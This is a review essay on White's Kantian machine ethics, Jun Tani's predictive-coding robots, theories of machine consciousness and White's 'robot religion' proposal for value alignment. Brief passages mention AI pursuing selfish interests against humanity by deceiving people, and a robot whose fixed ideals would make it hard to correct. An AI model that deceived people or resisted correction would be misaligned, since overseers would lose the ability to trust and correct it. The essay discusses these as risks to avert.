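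*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* reaches White's conclusion more directly, without appealing to cells and molecules. It draws on duty-based ethics to argue that ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, so a truly autonomous agent must be ethical. This avoids the gap between survival and morality, but engineers must still find out whether a particular machine is autonomous in the required sense or can merely pursue its goals without help.

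### From freedom to reliability

Early in the manuscript, White accepts that a Kantian agent must be free enough to act immorally sometimes, but by the end calls such agents "perfectly reliable". White's reason is that an agent in harmony with the kingdom of ends will be very reluctant to give that harmony up. Every other situation feels worse, so the agent keeps returning to the ideal.

The two claims can both be true, since an honest person is able to lie but may never do so. But reliability would then depend on the agent's character, and White has to show that this character would last. White also concedes that something could go wrong, saying that the reliability of these machines depends on "how thoroughly we corrupt them".

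Even a lasting good will would not guarantee good conduct. White's claim is mainly about what the agent attempts, and it allows for accidents. A well-meaning robot could still misjudge a fire and get someone killed. Versenyi had seen this difficulty and said that a perfectly safe robot would need almost infinite knowledge of what helps or harms people. He thought the only way to make robots safe was to make them "morally isomorphic" with human beings, meaning that they would have the same moral structure. White adopts this proposal, but human beings often do wrong, so sharing their moral structure would not by itself make a robot perfectly reliable.

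White says that ends which don't match the artificial conscience's "established ideal primitives" would be "forbidden". If engineers set these ideals and the robot cannot revise them, the artificial conscience looks much like the moral governor that White rejects. A robot that could revise them would be freer, but it might make them worse.

White also leaves responsibility unclear. Following Aristotle, White says that the thoroughly bad man is "not autonomous" and not a person. If wickedness removes autonomy, it is hard to see how anyone could blame the robot that set the fire. Kantians can avoid this problem by distinguishing the capacity for self-rule, which a wrongdoer keeps, from its proper use. White sometimes treats autonomy as a capacity and sometimes as an achievement, and the claim about reliability holds only if autonomy is an achievement.

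White therefore meets only part of Tonkens's challenge. The manuscript gives good reasons to think that making a Kantian agent need not be wrong, but it does not show how to build one that is both free and certain to behave well. In the closing pages, White questions whether machine ethicists should want obedient tools at all, which amounts to rejecting the goal Tonkens attributes to them.

### Responses and rival views

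An invited reply to White's articles appeared in the same issue of *AI and Society*. It describes White as strongly committed to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The reply objects on the basis of 4E cognition, a family of theories in which thinking involves the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. It proposes that a machine is autonomous when members of the moral community respond to its actions with what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called "reactive attitudes", such as gratitude or resentment.

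The functionalist reading fits the part of the manuscript where White says the mode of embodiment is "beside the point". But White also bases autonomy on the way living bodies produce themselves. He argues that a non-living machine could still be autonomous if it felt a similar tension between its material needs and its duty, but he does not fully explain why that tension would be enough without self-production.

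The alternative also has difficulty with the robot that sets the fire. Neighbours would be grateful to the robot until they learned that it had caused the fire, and then they would resent it. Either attitude would make the robot autonomous on this view, so the test could identify a responsible agent without showing whether it was a good one, whereas White wants autonomy to settle both questions.

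The articles have had little other visible response. PhilArchive shows two citations of the one on Aristotle.

Philosophers working independently of White disagree about whether a machine could be a moral agent in Kant's sense. Benossi and Bernecker (2022) argue in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* that robots could not possibly meet Kant's standards for moral agency, which directly contradicts White. White could accept the more limited objection that current AI systems lack genuine agency, because the manuscript is about what a properly designed machine could become and does not claim that one exists.

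Another position is that an AI system can follow Kantian principles without being a moral agent. Its designers could make it reject plans that treat people merely as means, much as a bank's software rejects a forbidden payment. This avoids most of Tonkens's objections, since such a system would have no dignity to violate and no reason to condemn its own existence. For Kant, however, an action has moral worth only when the agent does it from duty. Such a system would only act in accordance with duty, so White would count it as a well-made tool.

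## Robots, the self and value alignment: the work linked to Jun Tani's unit

White's Kantian argument requires a machine with ends of its own but doesn't explain how a machine could acquire them. Jun Tani's robots gave White a possible answer, because their goals change as they learn. Tani and other engineers designed and ran the experiments, many of which took place years before Tani's unit at OIST opened in 2017. White has mainly interpreted the results, and the later proposals for robots with moral ideals are White's own.

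### How the robots learn

Tani's robots are based on predictive coding, the theory that a brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. A neural network takes in the robot's camera image and joint angles and predicts both for the next moment. The motors move the joints toward the predicted angles, which changes what the robot senses. The difference between prediction and sensation runs back through the network and changes its internal state, which shapes the next prediction.

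In several of the experiments the network has a few extra values, which Tani calls parametric biases. They work rather like a dial, with one setting for each behaviour the robot has learned. During training, the errors adjust both the dial and the connections in the network. Afterwards the connections stay fixed and only the dial moves. The network finds the setting that would have best predicted the last few moments and uses it to predict what comes next.

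Tani developed this design independently of the free energy principle, a broader theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston holds that anything that keeps itself in one piece in a changing world must keep a quantity called free energy low. Tani and White write free energy, F, as:

F = −E_q[ln p(X | z)] + D_KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)]

Here X is what the robot senses and z is the hidden cause of it. The network's expectation about the cause before sensing anything is p(z), and its estimate afterwards is q(z). The first term is large when the estimate makes the sensation unlikely. The second penalises the estimate for moving far from the expectation.

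In an example with invented numbers, a robot knows two games, pushing a ball from side to side and lifting it at the centre. The network initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to pushing and 0.2 to lifting. The camera then shows the ball at the centre, where it appears with a probability of 0.1 during pushing and 0.6 during lifting.

| New probability of lifting | First term | Second term | Free energy |
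|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no change) | 1.94 | 0 | 1.94 |
| 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.38 | 1.61 |
| 1.0 (certainty) | 0.51 | 1.61 | 2.12 |

The best estimate is 0.6, which is the exact answer from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. In realistic cases the exact calculation has to cover every possible cause of the sensation, and there are usually too many, but a network can instead lower F in small steps. It can also reduce the error by acting to make the world match the prediction, which Friston calls active inference. The robot does this when its motors move its joints to the predicted angles.

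### A robot that switched games

The invented example resembles a 2006 experiment by Ito and colleagues, which Tani and White review. Human tutors trained a humanoid robot to push a ball from left to right and back and, in a separate routine, to grasp the ball at the centre, lift it and drop it. When the robot was later pushing the ball without help, the ball bounced too hard off one hand and rolled to the centre. The prediction error rose, the parametric biases moved to the setting for lifting, and the robot began to grasp and drop the ball.

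Nobody had programmed a rule for when the robot should switch between the two routines. Tani and White describe the switch as a shift in the robot's intention, which is an interpretation of the recorded changes in a few numbers and in the robot's movements. The experiment shows how a machine can change its goal without an instruction, but because people had taught the robot both routines, it doesn't show how a machine could acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

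Yamabico, a small wheeled robot, showed more independence in Tani's 1996 experiment. It explored a space full of obstacles until its battery ran out, and the experimenter arbitrarily picked a branch at each of about 200 points where the path divided. While the battery charged overnight, a network learned to predict what the robot would sense after each choice. Yamabico then knew enough about the layout to plan a way to a goal set by the experimenter, and one of its plans combined familiar stretches into a route it had never travelled.

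### Three papers on consciousness

In three newsletter papers from 2016 and 2017, White and Tani consider what such robots might reveal about consciousness. They start from the philosopher Piotr Boltuc's view that machines could be conscious, and that engineers should find out what generates consciousness in brains and then build something similar. Boltuc calls the central question "Is anybody home?" In the first paper, White and Tani examine several brain regions that might generate consciousness, and find that the sense of an experience as one's own also seems to involve memory, expectations about the future and concern for other people. They therefore doubt that consciousness has a single location and turn to robots, whose internal workings researchers can inspect completely.

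The second paper reviews Tani's research, and the third draws the philosophical conclusions. *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches* (White and Tani, 2017) describes three earlier experiments. In a navigation task, a robot alternated between periods of predicting its surroundings well and predicting them badly. The same alternation appeared when a humanoid robot and a person imitated each other's movements. In the third experiment, a robot arm broke its continuous movements into reusable pieces, and a higher level of the network learned to predict their order.

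Tani argues that the self appears briefly when prediction fails. Tani's favourite illustration is making coffee without noticing until the cup is in one's hand, whereas spilling the milk would have brought the activity to mind. The robot data fit this thesis but cannot confirm it, because they record when prediction errors rose, not whether the robot experienced anything.

Tani also looked for free will in robots. In one experiment, Tani took hold of a robot's hands to correct its movement, and the robot responded with movements Tani had not expected. Unexpected movements are, however, weak evidence of autonomy in Kant's sense. White and Tani describe a cycle in which the robot forms an intention, acts on it, meets the result and learns from it. They note that this cycle resembles the one in White's model of conscience.

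### Simulated and formal consciousness

White and Tani say that a machine has "simulated" consciousness if its designers only want it to behave convincingly, for instance to pass as human in conversation. They apply the term "formal consciousness" to systems that reproduce the structure from which consciousness arises, and they count Tani's robots among them. Formal consciousness has three conditions:

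- The system moves between stable and unstable states, and in doing so has to reconcile what it intends with what it perceives.
- It develops a "private language", meaning internal states that get their significance from its own history, and learns to generalise them into common terms.
- It shares a world of objects with other agents, which gives the common terms their meaning.

White and Tani use these conditions to distinguish their view from three others. John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols by rules, without understanding them, though he allowed that a machine could be conscious if it duplicated the causal powers of a brain. White and Tani reply that Tani's robots do more than match symbols, since they anticipate what will happen and revise themselves when wrong.

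Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues, ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole. On this theory, a system can be conscious without any contact with the outside world, and even a simple light sensor has a tiny amount of consciousness. White and Tani hold almost the opposite view, that consciousness arises when a system's fit with the world breaks down and the system has to restore it. Their third opponent, the AI researcher Goertzel, aims for a "reasonable approximation" of human consciousness by reproducing its characteristic patterns. White and Tani object that a machine could have all of these patterns without experiencing anything.

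Their own account is open to the same objection. The three conditions describe a structure, and a machine might have that structure without experiencing anything. White and Tani answer that people fail to recognise consciousness in such a machine because they avoid facing its source in themselves. This might explain why someone resists the conclusion, but it gives no reason to accept it. Their account also implies that an agent that fit the world perfectly would be conscious of nothing. Yet someone listening to a favourite song can predict nearly every note and still hear it vividly.

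White and Tani are more convincing on the free energy principle, which they think cannot explain consciousness on its own. A creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could stay in a dark room forever. Friston and his supporters reply that exploring brings information, which gives the creature more control later. White and Tani accept this as a reason to explore, but argue that a process that only settles into balance would lack the repeated breakdown and recovery they consider essential.

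### Minimal and narrative selves

The 2022 review applies this research to two senses of self. The minimal self is the immediate sense that an experience or action is one's own, and the narrative self is the person as the subject of a life story. In a later paper, White cites the review for the idea that the minimal self belongs to the fastest, lowest layers of a network and the narrative self to slower layers that join single events into longer episodes.

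The relevant experiments use networks whose layers run at different speeds. In one that Tani and White describe, tutors guided the hands of QRIO, a small humanoid robot made by Sony, through tasks such as grasping an object, lifting it several times and putting it back. The slow layer came to hold something like the plan for the whole task, while the fast layer handled each movement. In related work, Yamashita and Tani gave every layer the same speed, and the layers did not develop these separate roles.

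That comparison is good evidence that different timescales help a network organise its actions, but much weaker evidence about selves, because a plan for moving a block is very different from a life story. White and Tani say in the third newsletter paper that nobody had designed the robots for "myth-consciousness", their term for the ability to see one's whole life as an object, though they thought the robots had the potential for it.

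In the review, Tani and White also disagree with White's earlier preference for hybrid machines. They warn that hybrids, including Ron Sun's, may fail to connect their symbols with what a robot senses. They favour networks in which the higher and lower levels learn together from the same stream of experience.

### Morality from the inside out

White connected this research with machine ethics in a talk at OIST on 13 November 2017, *Machine Ethics* (White, 2017). According to the abstract, White distinguished two ways to make a machine moral. Researchers who work from the "outside-in" take rules from human experience and program them into the machine. White said such systems are fragile, and proposed working from the "inside-out", so that Kant's categorical imperative would emerge as the agent went about its ordinary activity among others.

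Tani's robots offer a partial precedent, since nobody wrote the rule for switching from pushing to lifting. But none of the experiments involved a moral choice. Reducing prediction error gives a robot a reason to understand people, but a skilled manipulator also needs to understand them. White therefore had to explain why a developing agent would come to care about justice, and the later papers try to explain this through how people acquire a purpose in life.

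### The lasting "I" and the changing "me"

The first attempt, White's *On a Possible Basis for Metaphysical Self Development* (2022), answers a challenge from the researcher Mateusz Woźniak. Predictive coding explains the self as a set of models that change with experience. Woźniak calls this changing self "me" and doubts that the theory can accommodate a constant "I" behind it.

White proposes that the "I" is a life project. During adolescence, the parts of the brain used to imagine the future become more separate from those used for immediate tasks. White thinks this lets a young person form an ideal of who to become, which guides them for life. The idea comes partly from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who described the self as a vocation that exerts pressure on the present. Each "me", such as the researcher or the parent, is a role that serves the project. The "I" is easiest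 to notice when someone refuses to go along with others, as a conscientious objector does.

Many adults would say that their purpose in life has changed several times since their teens. White could reply that a deeper project stayed the same, but would then need a way to identify it apart from what the person says and does. The brain research White cites shows that the relevant networks reorganise in adolescence, which is compatible with a lasting project but does not show that one forms.

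White thinks engineers could reproduce this development in layered networks like Tani's, and that robots with such a project would be candidates for rights. If so, a robot's lifelong values would depend on how its project formed.

### Robot religion

*Variable Value Alignment by Design; averting risks with robot religion* (2024) develops this into a proposal for value alignment. White accepts Versenyi's earlier idea of building robots that develop as people do. But people hold different values, so designers have to decide which ones a robot should develop.

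Georg Northoff and colleagues associate mental health with brain activity that fits the norms of the surrounding society, and have suggested AI devices that would steady a person's brain activity somewhat as a pacemaker steadies the heart. Saint Augustine measured his life against unchanging ideals that he associated with God, even where society disagreed. White compares the two views and sides mostly with Augustine, because fitting in is a poor standard when the society is falling apart, as Augustine thought Rome was.

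White uses "robot religion" to mean giving robots a commitment like Augustine's. Designers would train a robot on unchanging ethical principles alongside its everyday tasks. At times they would take it offline to reflect, much as a person prays or an adolescent imagines an audience, and it would look for cooperative and nonviolent ways to improve on unjust conditions. As described, this does not require the robot to believe in a god. White wants to avert the risk that AI without such principles will pursue short-sighted, selfish interests against those of humanity, for example by deceiving people.

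White hypothesizes that spindle neurons, a type of large brain cell, establish lasting links between routines learned in childhood and ideals formed in adolescence. One study he cites found that parents' religiosity was correlated with differences in how their children's brains were connected. This correlation does not show whether religion caused the differences or whether spindle neurons were involved.

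The proposal also brings back part of what White had rejected in 2017. If designers choose the principles and train the robot on them, its morality starts from outside. White says that once researchers understand the mechanism, the choice of ends will be "within designer control". A robot could still make the principles its own by reflecting on them. But White wants the ideals to resist change, which would make a robot that had learned a bad ideal hard to correct. Augustine adopted his lasting commitment as an adult, so even White's main example shows the value of being able to change.

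White's papers report no robot that has developed in this way. The 2024 paper only suggests experiments, including one that would check a robot's values by stimulating simulated spindle neurons.

### Self-abduction

White's 2025 chapter, *Self-abduction; oracles, ecocognition and purpose in life*, returns to people and uses "abduction" in two senses, forming a hypothesis and being led away. Adolescents lead themselves away from immediate concerns toward lifelong ideals, and their lives become a test of whether those ideals can work. White calls self-abduction "religious" when people commit to ends they cannot reach in their lifetimes. He wants scientific and academic institutions to support such people, and argues that commercial pressure now does the opposite.

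White contrasts this with an account of happiness by Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld, who advise people to look for steady, manageable ways to reduce error and to give up rigid goals that no longer let them do so. White objects that someone who followed this advice would have little reason to work on problems they will never see solved. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce kept doing such work through illness and poverty.

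Devotion of this kind can also be dangerous. White draws on the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, who studies how people come to identify so completely with a group that they will fight and die for it. Whitehouse wants to loosen such bonds, but White would rather direct them toward humanity as a whole. The same process can produce a reformer or a fanatic, depending on the ideal. The ideal matters even more for a robot, which White hopes could outlast individual people and carry their long-term aims forward.

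### The 2017 claims and language models

In the 2017 abstract, White said that earlier approaches to AI, including fairly recent neural networks, had aimed for general intelligence but "have failed – and will fail". White's reason was that they lacked "authentic subjective grounds for moral agency" and that none was truly autonomous.

As a forecast about ability, this has been poor so far. Most of the progress since then has come from language models, neural networks that learn mainly from text and need no robot body or adolescence. They now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which counts against the 2025 chapter's remark that computer systems "are not resources for historical creativity". White takes the term from Margaret Boden, who calls an idea historically creative if nobody has had it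 before. A new proof can meet that standard.

The claim about morality is harder to judge, because proving a theorem does not show that a system has values of its own. Language models fit neither of White's two approaches very well. They learn moral ideas from human writing, and developers then shape their behaviour with further training rather than writing morality into them as a set of logical rules.

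If a model trained on ethical principles and moral examples behaved well in situations unlike any in its training, this would partly support White, who wants principles and examples to guide an agent where no rule applies. But it would also weaken the case that a machine must develop as a human does, since the model would have learned from text its developers chose. White's proposal could still have an advantage if values formed through a robot's own experience held up better under pressure, but nobody can compare the two approaches until someone builds such a robot.
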